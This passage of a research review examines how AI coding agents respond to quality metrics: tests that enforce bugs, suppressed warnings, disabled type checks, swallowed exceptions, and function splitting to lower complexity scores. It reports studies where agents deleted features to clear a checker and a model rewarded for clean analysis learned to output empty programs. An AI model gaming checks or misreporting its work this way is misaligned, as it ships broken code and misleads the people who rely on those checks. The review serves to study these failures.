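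*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people in a few projects by measuring coverage before and after commits that added tests. Agents' commits raised statement coverage by an average of 0.072 percentage points in a project called liam and 0.030 points in another, appkit. These gains are tiny because each commit is a small part of a whole codebase. In appkit, agents' tests raised branch coverage by 0.183 points, compared with 0.008 for people's tests. In a third project, helper, agents' tests changed almost nothing, while people's raised branch coverage by 0.213 points. The researchers conclude that agents match or exceed human developers, but this result is tentative because the comparison covers so few projects and one of them points the other way.

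### Tests that lock in a bug

A test can have a precise assertion and still be harmful if the expected value is wrong. Suppose `fee` has its 0 and 5 swapped when an agent writes tests for it. The agent reads the code, sees that it charges 5 to deliver an order of 60, and writes `assert fee(60, False) == 5`. The test passes and counts towards coverage. When someone later corrects the function, the test fails, so the correction looks like a bug.

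Zhao and colleagues' finding that coverage stops being a reliable guide when the code already has a bug fits this pattern. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a language model writes tests that enforce a bug. They used 145 pull requests from three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The experiment had four steps:

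1. The researchers inserted small, deliberate faults into code that each pull request had changed, or close to it.
2. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model-written test could detect, which showed that the fault was detectable.
3. They gave the faulty version to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, along with the code from before the pull request. The model never saw the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and covered the changed lines.
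4. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

The table shows the share of tests with each outcome, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| On faulty code | On correct code | Effect | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% (8.4–26.2) | 8.4% (5.6–11.6) | 16.9% (12.8–20.1) |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% (1.3–4.7) | 2.4% (1.7–3.3) | 4.8% (3.4–5.9) |
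| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 64.6% (50.8–77.9) | 69.5% (60.3–77.0) | 41.4% (34.6–46.4) |
| Fails | Fails | Is invalid | 15.9% (9.3–24.8) | 19.7% (12.6–28.5) | 37.0% (30.6–46.3) |

In every project, tests that enforced the inserted fault were at least three times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test asserting that this call should raise an error.

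Much of the imbalance comes from the rule for accepting tests. A generator that keeps only passing tests discards any test that reveals a fault in the code it was given, because such a test fails. Charoosaei and colleagues could count the revealing tests only because they also saved tests that were still failing when the model ran out of turns, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. A coding agent that keeps editing a failing test until it passes can also remove evidence of a bug without intending to hide it.

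These percentages don't measure how many agent-written tests enforce bugs in practice. Every version the model was given contained a fault, whereas most real changes don't have one at the exact spot being tested. The faults were also artificial, and the researchers tested only one small model. Their test generator had a narrow task, while a coding agent might also read the documentation or the original bug report to learn what the code should do.

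The bad tests tended to last. The researchers followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and a test that enforced it through the projects' later pull requests. Depending on the project, 83% to 91% of the pairs survived to the end of the study period, with the test still accepting the fault. Most of the others dropped out because someone rewrote the faulty code. The projects' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy pairs, but only 6% of the Qiskit pairs and 8% of the pandas pairs.

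### Tests that no longer check the updated behaviour

A good test can also end up checking too little when the code around it changes. jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, changed how it indents the HTML it produces. An existing test called `unwrap` removed all line breaks from the output before comparing it with the expected text, so it kept passing but could not detect whether the new indentation was right. jsoup's developer noticed this and rewrote the test to compare the formatted output.

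In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this change and 313 others from ten Java projects to see whether agents would notice too. Each agent received the changed code with the old tests and had to update the tests. The researchers then compared the agent's edits with the developers' own. They tried seven combinations of agent and model, with agents including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

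Each agent's F1 score combines the share of the developers' test changes that the agent found with the share of its own edits that matched theirs. Out of a possible 100%, the average was about 60% for tests that the code change had broken, 53% for behaviour that needed new tests, and 36% for "stale" tests like `unwrap`, which still passed. Agents found only 42% of the stale tests that developers had updated.

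The choice of agent or model made little difference, with overall scores all between 45.7% and 49.4%. Shang and colleagues attribute the weakness to how agents work: they run the tests and fix what fails, so they have no prompt to look at stale tests that still pass. The instructions told the agents that passing tests were not enough and suggested checking the coverage of the changed code. But coverage won't expose the problem in a test like `unwrap`, which can run the new code and discard the part of the result that matters.

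Stale tests are hard to find with simple methods. In the same study, a search that flagged every test directly calling changed code found 59% of the stale tests, more than the agents did, but fewer than 2% of the tests it flagged were stale.

The benchmark includes only changes where a developer did update the tests, so it can't show whether people are better at this. The developers' edits are also just one reasonable way to update a test suite. Still, given this result, the finding that pull requests with agents modify existing tests less often may mean that agents are leaving alone some tests that need changing.

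### What carries over from the human record

Human developers and agents both write tests that run code but check nothing, which is the clearest parallel between them. In the Java projects, these tests were less common when agents took part. Agents probably also write tests that check only a mock, since they add mocks often, but none of these studies counted such tests. Hora earlier found human developers excluding untested code from coverage reports. The large studies of agents' pull requests and commits did not examine whether agents do this too.

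It is harder to say whether agents write hollow tests to raise a score. Students in the Virginia Tech course knew that coverage counted towards their grade, and many of the surveyed developers said they sometimes write tests purely for coverage. But Hora and Robbes, Milanese and colleagues, and Dipongkor and colleagues studied public projects without recording which ones had a coverage target or whether the agents knew of it, so their data can't link hollow tests to a coverage target.

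The two experiments made coverage part of the task. Charoosaei and colleagues had their model revise each test until it covered the changed lines, and Shang and colleagues put coverage requirements in the prompt. But neither team ran the same task without the coverage goal, so their results can't separate the effect of that goal from the models' general difficulty working out what the code is supposed to do.

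## Do agents silence warnings instead of fixing them?

Agents sometimes silence a warning without fixing its cause, or clear it by removing something the project needs. In one experiment, three models often cleared a rule violation by deleting the new feature that contained it. In public TypeScript projects, agents' pull requests also switch off type checking more often than people's do. Suppression comments are the most obvious way to silence a warning but the least studied. No published study appears to count the suppressions that agents add in ordinary work.

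### Switching off the type checker

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript whose compiler includes a type checker. The compiler strips out the type declarations before the program runs, so they don't change what the program does. Suppose the shop's web form again supplies an order total as text, this time "40", to a TypeScript version of `checkout` that expects a number:

```typescript
function checkout(total: number, member: boolean) {
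  return total + fee(total, member);
}

const entered: string = "40";

checkout(entered, false);                       // error: text is not a number
checkout(entered as any, false);                // no error, returns "405"
checkout(entered as unknown as number, false);  // no error, returns "405"
checkout(Number(entered), false);               // no error, returns 45
```

Only the last call fixes the bug. Like `Any` in Python, `any` turns off type checking for a value. The third call uses a forced cast, which makes the compiler treat the text as a number without converting it. Both remove the error, but the program still has text where it needs a number, so JavaScript joins the "40" and the 5 end to end, and a customer who owes 45 gets a bill for 405.

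Programmers can also put an exclamation mark after a value, called a non-null assertion, to make the compiler assume that the value is never missing. A "@ts-ignore" comment hides every compilation error on a line, and the linter Biome has a rule against it, *noTsIgnore*.

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared how agents and people use these constructs. The study started with about 39,000 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection. Keyword rules and then a language model picked out the ones that changed types in TypeScript code, leaving 545 by five agents and 269 by people.

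On average, agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times and people's 0.24 times, a ratio of nine.

Despite the ratio, a typical agent pull request adds `any` rarely or never. Lee and colleagues report an effect size of 0.32, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the data. The spread is therefore about 1.92 ÷ 0.32 = 6 additions per pull request. With averages so close to zero, a spread that wide means that a small number of pull requests account for most of the additions. The comparison also doesn't adjust for pull request size. Agents differed too, with Cursor adding `any` about 2.5 times for each time it removed one and GitHub Copilot removing more than it added.

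Agents also used non-null assertions and type assertions, which include forced casts, more often than people did. Their pull requests averaged 5.5 to 6.7 different advanced type features, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for people. But this count combines the shortcuts with features that make type checking stricter, so it doesn't measure how often agents bypass the checker.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put getting code to compile ahead of type safety. Their data fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because the study doesn't record whether the compiler had reported an error before the agent wrote `any`. An agent that uses `any` in its first draft writes loosely typed code without silencing a warning.

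The study also found that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%. They accepted 25.3% of people's pull requests and rejected 2.6%, and the other 72% had neither outcome, presumably because they were still open. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of people's, so the agents' higher overall acceptance rate may not mean that reviewers overlook the shortcuts.

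### Suppression comments

People routinely suppress warnings. Hu and colleagues found suppressions in about one in six of the Python files they examined. Studies of agents tend to count the warnings a tool reports, which can't reveal suppression. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), for example, ran SonarQube on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged pull requests by agents, so hiding ten warnings would look the same as fixing ten. Agents don't hide every warning, since warnings rose in projects that adopted Cursor.

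*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) comes closest to directly counting how often agents silence warnings, though its agent was allowed to suppress them. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to clear SonarQube warnings from Java projects. For each warning, it read the rule and the surrounding code and decided whether the warning was valid. It then tried to fix valid warnings and suppress false alarms, usually with a "NOSONAR" comment, which hides every warning on its line. The system accepted a change only if the project still built, the warning disappeared without causing new ones, and the tests passed.

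The agent suppressed 303 of 1,000 warnings, some with good reason. In one project, SonarQube warned that a function passed two version numbers in the wrong order. The agent looked up where the code used the functions involved, found the swap was deliberate because it reversed a comparison, and suppressed the warning.

One of the researchers checked by hand 100 warnings that the agent had judged to be false alarms and found that 19 were valid. The system's automatic checks can't catch this mistake, because a comment removes the warning without changing how the program runs. The agent made the opposite mistake less often. Of 191 warnings that it judged valid, 5 were false alarms.

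This imbalance doesn't show that the agent was trying to avoid work, because the researchers attributed 11 of the 24 mistakes to the model contradicting information it already had, and another 11 to unclear rules or too little context. The 19% is also not an estimate for everyday work, because the hand-checked sample had one warning per rule, which gave rare rules as much weight as common ones. Newer models may also judge warnings better.

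An informal count of suppressions in everyday sessions is too weak to rely on. *code quality signals analysis*, an anonymous web page, reports 2,283 suppressions across 4,656 sessions with a coding agent called Amp, and workarounds in 71.6% of a group of sessions with errors. A companion page, *all insights*, says more than 100 AI agents did the analysis. They worked from session transcripts, so they may have counted suppressions that the coding agent had only read in existing files. The counts also don't show how many suppressions ended up in merged code.

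The documentation for thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter* calls unexplained suppressions a common problem with AI assistants, and the linter's error message tells the agent not to add one without a person's permission. By contrast, *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, includes a lint message that asks the agent either to replace `any` with a proper type or to suppress the warning and give a reason. An agent that suppresses the warning and gives a reason is following instructions, so counting every suppression as gaming would overstate the problem.

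### Swallowed errors

Code can also hide problems while the program is running. When something goes wrong, such as a declined card, a program raises an exception, which stops it unless the code catches the exception and handles it. Code that catches an exception and carries on as if nothing had happened has "swallowed" it:

```python
def checkout(total, member, payments):
    amount = total + fee(total, member)
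    try:
        payments.charge(amount)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "paid"
```

If the charge fails, this version still returns "paid", so the shop ships an unpaid order. A test with a mock that accepts every charge would not catch this.

According to Daniel Vaughan's (2026) summary, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that overly broad exception handling was the most common issue in AI-written commits, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of the total. Without a human comparison, this doesn't show that agents do it more than people.

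Vaughan recommends running a linter while the agent works and blocking the agent whenever certain warnings appear. One of the chosen rules, E722, forbids a bare "except:" but allows "except Exception:", so the code above would pass. An agent could clear the warning by adding the word "Exception" and still swallow the error.

In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) compares AI and human code using a scanner of the same name, which looks for code that hides its own failures. The scan covered 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 from pull requests with no sign of AI use. The two groups matched in programming language and file size, and no project supplied more than four of the human files.

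The scanner flagged 263 cases of swallowed or neutralised exceptions in the AI-attributed files and 185 in the human ones, or 42% more in the AI-attributed files. An earlier pilot with 300 files in each group found 61 and 43, the same ratio. The AI-attributed files had fewer problems with unsupervised background tasks (80 against 96), and several other checks came out nearly even. This makes it less likely that the scanner flags more of everything in AI code.

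The evidence is limited. Parris is the sole author and designed the scanner around the idea that AI code conceals failure. The scanner relies on rules of thumb, and some of the patterns it flags are reasonable in context. The two groups may also contain different kinds of software. For example, a program that depends on unreliable web services has more reason to catch exceptions than a maths library does. The scanner can't identify who wrote a flagged line, so some of the 263 cases may be human code in files that agents edited.

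Parris suggests the pattern comes from training, because people who rate a model's code may penalise a crash more than a quiet failure. The file comparison doesn't test this, but Parris proposes doing so by comparing models before and after training on human ratings.

### Deleting the feature that breaks a rule

Suppose a pull request adds `receipts.py`, which produces receipts but imports a function from the website's code. The project forbids that import because receipts should also work without the website. A good repair would move the shared function somewhere that both parts can use. Deleting `receipts.py` would also end the violation, but it would leave the shop unable to produce receipts.

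Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested how often agents take the second route. The experiment used 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects, with 31 planted defects between them. Most broke project rules, such as which parts of the code may depend on each other. Anthropic's Claude Code ran three of the company's models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the medium Sonnet 5.5 and the large Fable 5.1. Each model worked on every pull request five times under each of three conditions, for 125 runs per condition:

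1. The agent reviewed the pull request without a checker and fixed any problems it found.
2. The agent received a list of violations from a commercial checker, CodeAssure, with the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. It could make a second attempt if any remained.
3. The agent received the same list, but the checker also reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request added.

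The table shows how many of the 125 runs got rid of the defects by removing the feature. Wynter counted a feature as removed if the agent deleted or emptied a new non-test file, or undid a rename that was the purpose of the pull request.

| Condition | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Checker without deletion check | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| Checker with deletion check | 7 | 2 | 0 |

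The largest model deleted the feature most often when it worked without a checker, in 35% of its runs. But these runs are a poor test of gaming, because the agent had no score to improve. It may have decided that a file that broke the project's rules shouldn't be merged. Fable also removed the feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests with no planted defect, where there was no violation to hide.

Comparing the two checker conditions is a better test. The agents had the same task and the same list of violations, and the only difference was whether the checker flagged deleted files. When it didn't, removals rose from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. The agents often deleted files when that gave them a clean report, even though they could usually make a proper repair when deletions were flagged.

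The result fits the definition of metric gaming, but it doesn't show what the agents intended. The deletion check closes a loophole, but agents can also learn from it that someone wants the file kept, which they may not have known. More runs needed a second attempt when the check was on (46 instead of 19 for Sonnet), which suggests that agents often still deleted the file at first and restored it after the checker flagged the deletion.

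Giving agents a checker to satisfy did not always make them delete more, either. When the checker ran with its deletion check off, Haiku removed more features than it did with no checker, Sonnet removed about as many, and Fable removed far fewer. Fable may have deleted less because the checker gave it a description of what a good repair should achieve.

A score based only on whether the defect was gone would have counted some runs as successes even though the code no longer compiled or had lost the feature. With the deletion check off, that score would be 86% for Haiku, 97% for Sonnet and 100% for Fable, but only 54%, 70% and 85% of runs ended with code that compiled and kept the feature. Turning the check on raised those shares by 15, 21 and 8 percentage points, though the increase for Fable was not statistically significant.

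The deletion check also missed some deletions because it looked only for missing or empty files. In 21 Python runs across the study, the agent kept the new file but deleted its data validation code, which removed both the forbidden import and the behaviour the pull request was meant to add. Eight of these runs had the deletion check on.

A checker can also lead an agent to fix less than it would have without one. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of its five runs with the full checker, Haiku fixed only that call and left the other three broken. Without the checker, it fixed all four calls in every run. Haiku appears to have treated the list of violations as complete, and nothing here suggests it was trying to cheat.

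Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason for caution, although the outcome of every run is public. The agents also could not compile code or run tests, so deleting a file may have looked safer than a rewrite they couldn't check. All three models came from one company. Nine free analysis tools together found only 8 of the 31 planted defects, so these weren't typical lint warnings. Agents may behave differently when a warning concerns an unused variable instead of a whole feature.

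### When a clean report is the training reward

In Wynter's experiment, the incentive came from the task instructions, but it can also come from training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only when an automatic analyser found no problems in its code. The model learned to produce empty programs or programs containing only comments, which have nothing for the analyser to flag.

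This is the clearest evidence that rewarding a clean report can cause gaming, because the researchers set the reward themselves and saw what the model learned. They describe this early experiment only briefly, and it doesn't show how often finished coding agents do anything similar. A later review, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), cites a milder version of the result from Skopin and Kotelnikov, in which penalties for warnings alone pushed small models towards shorter code.

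Yao and colleagues responded by adding tests to the reward:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and α sets how much it counts. The researchers averaged the quality and test scores, which makes α 0.5. A clean program that passes every test earns 1. An empty program that passes no tests earns 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but has a single warning.

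## What happens when agents are told to reduce complexity?

Agents given a complexity limit usually meet it, largely by splitting big functions into smaller ones. In the most thorough experiment, most of the score's improvement disappeared when the researchers put the pieces back together. The agents' programs passed about as many tests as before, and on one benchmark most models also wrote programs with fewer decisions overall. Splitting is metric gaming only if it leaves the code no easier to understand and change, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does.

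### What agents do without a limit

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and had to extend the code it had already written. It never saw the tests, and the standard prompt asked only for a correct program.

On a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines at the start to 240 by the eighth stage, and its cyclomatic complexity (the number of decision points plus one) rose from 13 to 92. The function repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, though one shared helper would have been enough.

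Across 15 models, complexity became more concentrated in large functions in 77% of runs. The same measurement on the histories of 473 open-source Python projects showed this in 53% of them. On average, functions with a complexity above 10 held 68% of the complexity in the agents' code and 34% in the open-source projects. The comparison is loose, because the agents were writing new command-line programs from scratch and most of the open-source projects had been maintained for years.

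*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the projects that adopted Cursor, SonarQube warnings rose by 30% and total cognitive complexity by 42%, beyond what the similar projects would predict for the same months. Cognitive complexity resembles cyclomatic complexity but adds a penalty for decisions nested inside other decisions. Both increases lasted, while a surge in new code faded after two months.

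Much of the increase came from growth, since a bigger codebase has more decision points and more warnings. After allowing for size, He and colleagues found about 9% more complexity in projects that adopted Cursor, but no detectable difference in warnings. They identified these projects by a Cursor settings file, so they don't know how much of the code Cursor wrote. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

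*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a follow-up on more autonomous agents, reports similar increases of roughly 18% in warnings and 39% in cognitive complexity. Some of the projects that adopted agents already differed from their matched comparison projects before adoption, which weakens the case that the agents caused the increases.

### The erosion index

To measure how concentrated complexity is, Orlanski and colleagues defined an erosion index. It gives each function a weight and then takes the share of the total weight that sits in functions above a complexity of 10:

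weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion index = weight of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ weight of all functions

Suppose the shop's program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and another with a complexity of 4 and 9 lines. Their weights are 12 × √36 = 72 and 4 × √9 = 12, so the index is 72 ÷ (72 + 12), or about 0.86.

Suppose a program consists of a single function with 11 decisions. An agent splits them among three helpers, which get 4, 4 and 3, and leaves a short caller that runs the helpers in order.

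| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of each function | 12 | 5, 5, 4 and 1 |
| Total complexity | 12 | 15 |
| Decisions in the program | 11 | 11 |
| Erosion index | 1 | 0 |

As with any split, total complexity rises slightly and every decision remains in the code, but the index falls from the worst possible score to the best. The number of lines doesn't affect this result, because all the code is above the complexity limit before the split and below it afterwards.

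The cutoff also means that a program of a hundred functions that each score 10 has an index of 0. Simplifying a function from 40 to 11 leaves it in the eroded share, but trimming one from 11 to 10 removes its whole weight from that share. An agent trying to lower the index therefore gains most from trimming functions just over the limit and splitting large ones until every part is under it.

### An experiment with complexity reports

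Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tested what agents do when they receive complexity scores while they work. They ran each task under five conditions:

- The agent received no messages about quality.
- After each turn that changed code, the agent received a reminder with general advice on readable, well-tested code.
- The agent received the reminder and a list of the functions it had just changed whose complexity was above 6.
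- The agent received the reminder and a list of changed functions with new or edited lines that its own tests did not run.
- The agent received the reminder and both lists.

The reminder-only condition matters because frequent messages about quality could change an agent's work even without measurements. The reminder contained the same advice in all four conditions that used it, which was to move "coherent responsibilities" into clearly named helpers and merge repeated branches, without creating arbitrary one-line wrappers, deleting required behaviour or weakening tests.

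The four models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and two whose weights anyone can download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Each model worked on three benchmarks. Agents rebuilt 25 Python libraries from their specifications in Commit0, worked through 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, and made 35 updates to six existing projects in SWE-EVO. The researchers judged the finished programs with held-out tests, which the agents were not supposed to see. They discarded 36 Commit0 runs in which agents had accessed hidden material or finished library code.

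The table compares the complexity list with the reminder alone. The last column shows the change in the share of held-out tests passed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark and model | Erosion index with reminder only | Change with complexity list | Change in tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.123 | +2.7 (−1.8 to 7.3) |
| Commit0, GLM | 0.231 | −0.120 | +1.4 (−6.3 to 9.1) |
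| Commit0, Haiku | 0.122 | −0.070 | −2.7 (−9.9 to 4.6) |
| Commit0, Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | −0.4 (−8.8 to 8.0) |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | 0.430 | −0.428 | +1.9 (−0.7 to 4.5) |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | 0.530 | −0.529 | −1.4 (−4.2 to 1.4) |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | 0.046 | −0.045 | +1.5 (−6.1 to 9.1) |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) |

Erosion fell for every model on both benchmarks, and to almost zero on SlopCodeBench. The agents were clearly responding to the list. On SlopCodeBench, 94% to 97% of the functions on the list were under the limit by the end, compared with 4% to 18% of the over-limit functions that agents edited when given only the reminder.

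The effect on SWE-EVO was much smaller, partly because the agents were editing large existing projects, where most of the finished code was not theirs to restructure. The complexity list lowered the index by 0.003 to 0.011, from an average starting level of 0.330, and the result was statistically clear for only two of the four models.

None of the eight changes in tests passed is distinguishable from zero, though the wider intervals are consistent with losses of several points. The one sign of a loss is on SlopCodeBench, where agents given both lists passed 1.7 points fewer tests on average (interval −3.6 to +0.1). In a further analysis, added after seeing the first results, Chapados and colleagues estimated that the odds of passing a test were 0.82 times those with the reminder alone (0.70 to 0.96), which would lower a 75% chance of passing to about 71%. The complexity list by itself shows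 no such loss, with an average change of +0.3 points. If the loss is real, it may come from pursuing two targets within a fixed limit on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

On SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone cut the erosion index by between 0.133 and 0.383 compared with no messages. For Haiku, the reminder lowered the index by 0.383, and adding the complexity list lowered it by only another 0.045. So some agents can write less concentrated code when asked, without needing a score.

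Asking for simpler code at the start of each stage seems to do less than giving repeated feedback. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that warned against huge functions, heavy nesting and long chains of "if" statements. It lowered average erosion by 34% to 57% across three OpenAI models, but code from two of them still deteriorated from stage to stage. With the complexity list, the index stayed at or below 0.022 at every stage. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a clean comparison.

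### Coverage feedback made erosion worse

The coverage list did not reduce erosion, and on SlopCodeBench it made erosion worse. Compared with the reminder alone, the erosion index rose by 0.067 for DeepSeek, 0.056 for GLM and 0.108 for Luna. Haiku's increase of 0.014 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Agents acted on the coverage list. When DeepSeek edited functions with incomplete coverage on SlopCodeBench, coverage later rose for 95% of those functions with the list and 17% with the reminder. But coverage feedback had no detectable effect on held-out tests for any model on any benchmark. A team that watched only coverage would have seen it improve and missed that complexity was becoming more concentrated.

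Chapados and colleagues don't explain the rise in erosion. Agents may have spent their effort on tests instead of tidying the code, or avoided restructuring functions their tests already covered. Adding the complexity list removed the problem. Erosion on SlopCodeBench was nearly as low with both lists as with the complexity list alone.

### Undoing the splits

To find out how much of the improvement came from splitting, the researchers recalculated each finished program's score as if every function called from only one place were written inside its caller (known as inlining).

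In the earlier example, the caller uses each of the three helpers once. Inlining them restores a single function with a complexity of 12, and the index returns to 1, so none of the improvement remains. If the agent had also merged some duplicate cases and removed three decisions, the rebuilt function would have a complexity of 9. The index would stay at 0 because the program would have fewer decisions.

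The next table compares the results for the complexity list with those for the reminder. The falls differ slightly from those in the earlier table because the audit paired the runs differently.

| Benchmark and model | Fall in erosion index | Fall left after inlining | Change in total branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | 0.134 | 0.023 | +1% |
| Commit0, GLM | 0.124 | 0.029 | 0% |
| Commit0, Haiku | 0.065 | 0.011 | +4% |
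| Commit0, Luna | 0.268 | 0.075 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | 0.424 | 0.044 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | 0.527 | 0.076 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | 0.043 | 0.029 | −4% |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | 0.692 | 0.063 | −14% |

On Commit0, 3% to 46% of the fall remained, counting the runs with both lists. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Haiku's percentage there means little because it had so little erosion at the start.

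In both conditions, inlining removes sensible helpers along with arbitrary ones, including helpers that the libraries' original authors wrote. Chapados and colleagues therefore use it to check how much the score depends on splitting, and don't claim that it measures what splitting caused.

Splitting functions can't explain the fall in total branches on SlopCodeBench, shown in the table's last column, because splitting a function doesn't remove any branches. With both lists included, total branches fell by 14% to 21% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, and their programs also became 3% to 10% shorter. The agents could have removed duplicate branches, as in the repair that forge's main function needed, where a single helper replaces seven identical pairs of branches. Handling fewer cases would also reduce the number of branches, but it would probably cause more failures on the held-out tests, and the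 complexity list alone produced no detectable increase in failures.

On Commit0, the total barely changed for DeepSeek and GLM. Their lower scores there came almost entirely from rearranging the same decisions.

### Is splitting an improvement?

The first evidence that this is gaming is the size of the drop after inlining. Most of the reduction came from the edit that lowers the agents' target number with the least effort, and on Commit0 two of the models left as many decisions in the code as before. A team would be wrong to read the fall in erosion as a fall in complexity.

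But agents that split functions were also following the reminder, which recommended extracting helpers. McCabe had the same repair in mind when he proposed the limit. A function that checks an order, calculates its price and records the sale is easier to test as three functions, even if they contain the same decisions. Chapados and colleagues reviewed the 20 largest reductions in erosion from the DeepSeek and GLM runs and judged that in 17 of them the agent had divided the code into named, testable concepts. This is evidence that agents weren't splitting functions arbitrarily, but the sample is small and the largest reductions may not be typical.

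*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) found the same behaviour in a much larger experiment. An agent cleaned up 24,620 solutions to programming contests twice, once on its own judgement and once with a quality score and a list of problems from the tool CodeScene. (Borg also works for the company that makes CodeScene.) On its own judgement, the agent mostly renamed variables. With CodeScene's feedback, the share of its edits that extracted code into a new function rose from 6% to 45% in Java and from 5% to 24% in Python.

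Overlong and deeply nested functions became much less common. But in Java, the number of functions with too many inputs grew from 1,080 to 4,825, a 347% increase, compared with 161% when the agent worked without the score. Splitting functions in the wrong places would likely have this effect, because steps that share many variables then have to pass them from one new function to the next.

The agent's programs also passed their tests less often when it had the score, by 2 to 9 percentage points depending on the language. That agent could not see any tests, whereas the agents in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* could write and run their own, which may be why their results held up better.

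Researchers disagree on how many helper methods are too many. The prompt Orlanski and colleagues used to discourage bad code listed "a ton of helper methods" among the faults to avoid, while the reminder in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* encouraged helpers as long as each had a clear job. An agent that follows one set of instructions can therefore produce code that looks careless under the other.

### Does lower complexity help whoever changes the code next?

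Complexity limits are meant to make code easier to change, so the best test of splitting up code is whether the next change is easier. The evidence so far suggests that complexity scores are only a weak indicator of this.

In SlopCodeBench, the erosion index at one stage had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next (−0.02). It correlated weakly with the cost of completing the next stage (0.17), while the number of lines predicted that cost much better (0.50).

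In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed function bodies from real projects and had agents write new ones. They then asked the same agents to solve a later task, starting from either the agent's version or the original human code. Agents did worse when they started from agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

Differences in cyclomatic and cognitive complexity did not predict which version would cause the failure. Changes in how the agent's version checked inputs or handled errors were a better predictor, such as quietly using a default value where the human code raised an error. These results suggest that a complexity limit would miss some of what makes agents' code hard to build on. They are weaker evidence about splitting, because the agents had to fill in existing functions, which limited how much they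 could reorganise the code.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a similar failure. An agent's fix passed the current tests but corrected only the symptoms those tests covered, while the developers' fix applied to the whole module. A later task, accepting "sun" as the end of a weekday range, succeeded on the developers' version but failed on the agent's.

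The closest evidence on splitting comes from *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026). Trivedi and Schmitt, who both work for the maker of SonarQube, built six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one was much cleaner by SonarQube's rules. Claude Code attempted 33 tasks on both versions and passed about 91% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

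The saving in tokens disappeared on the 13 tasks that involved very complex functions, and two cases suggest why. In one project, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that each passed the work to about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another project, the clean-up had added helpers around some complicated logic but left the logic unchanged, and the agent read 8% more tokens. Token use varies a lot between runs of the same task, so the 8% could be noise. Still, both cases fit the common-sense view that splitting a function helps when it lets the next reader skip most of the code.

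The Cursor study by He and colleagues points to a bigger effect. It estimates that when a project's complexity rises, the project adds considerably less code the following month. This may be because complex code is harder to work on, but a project can also add less code because it has less left to build. The study also measured the complexity of whole codebases, which splitting functions may hardly change.

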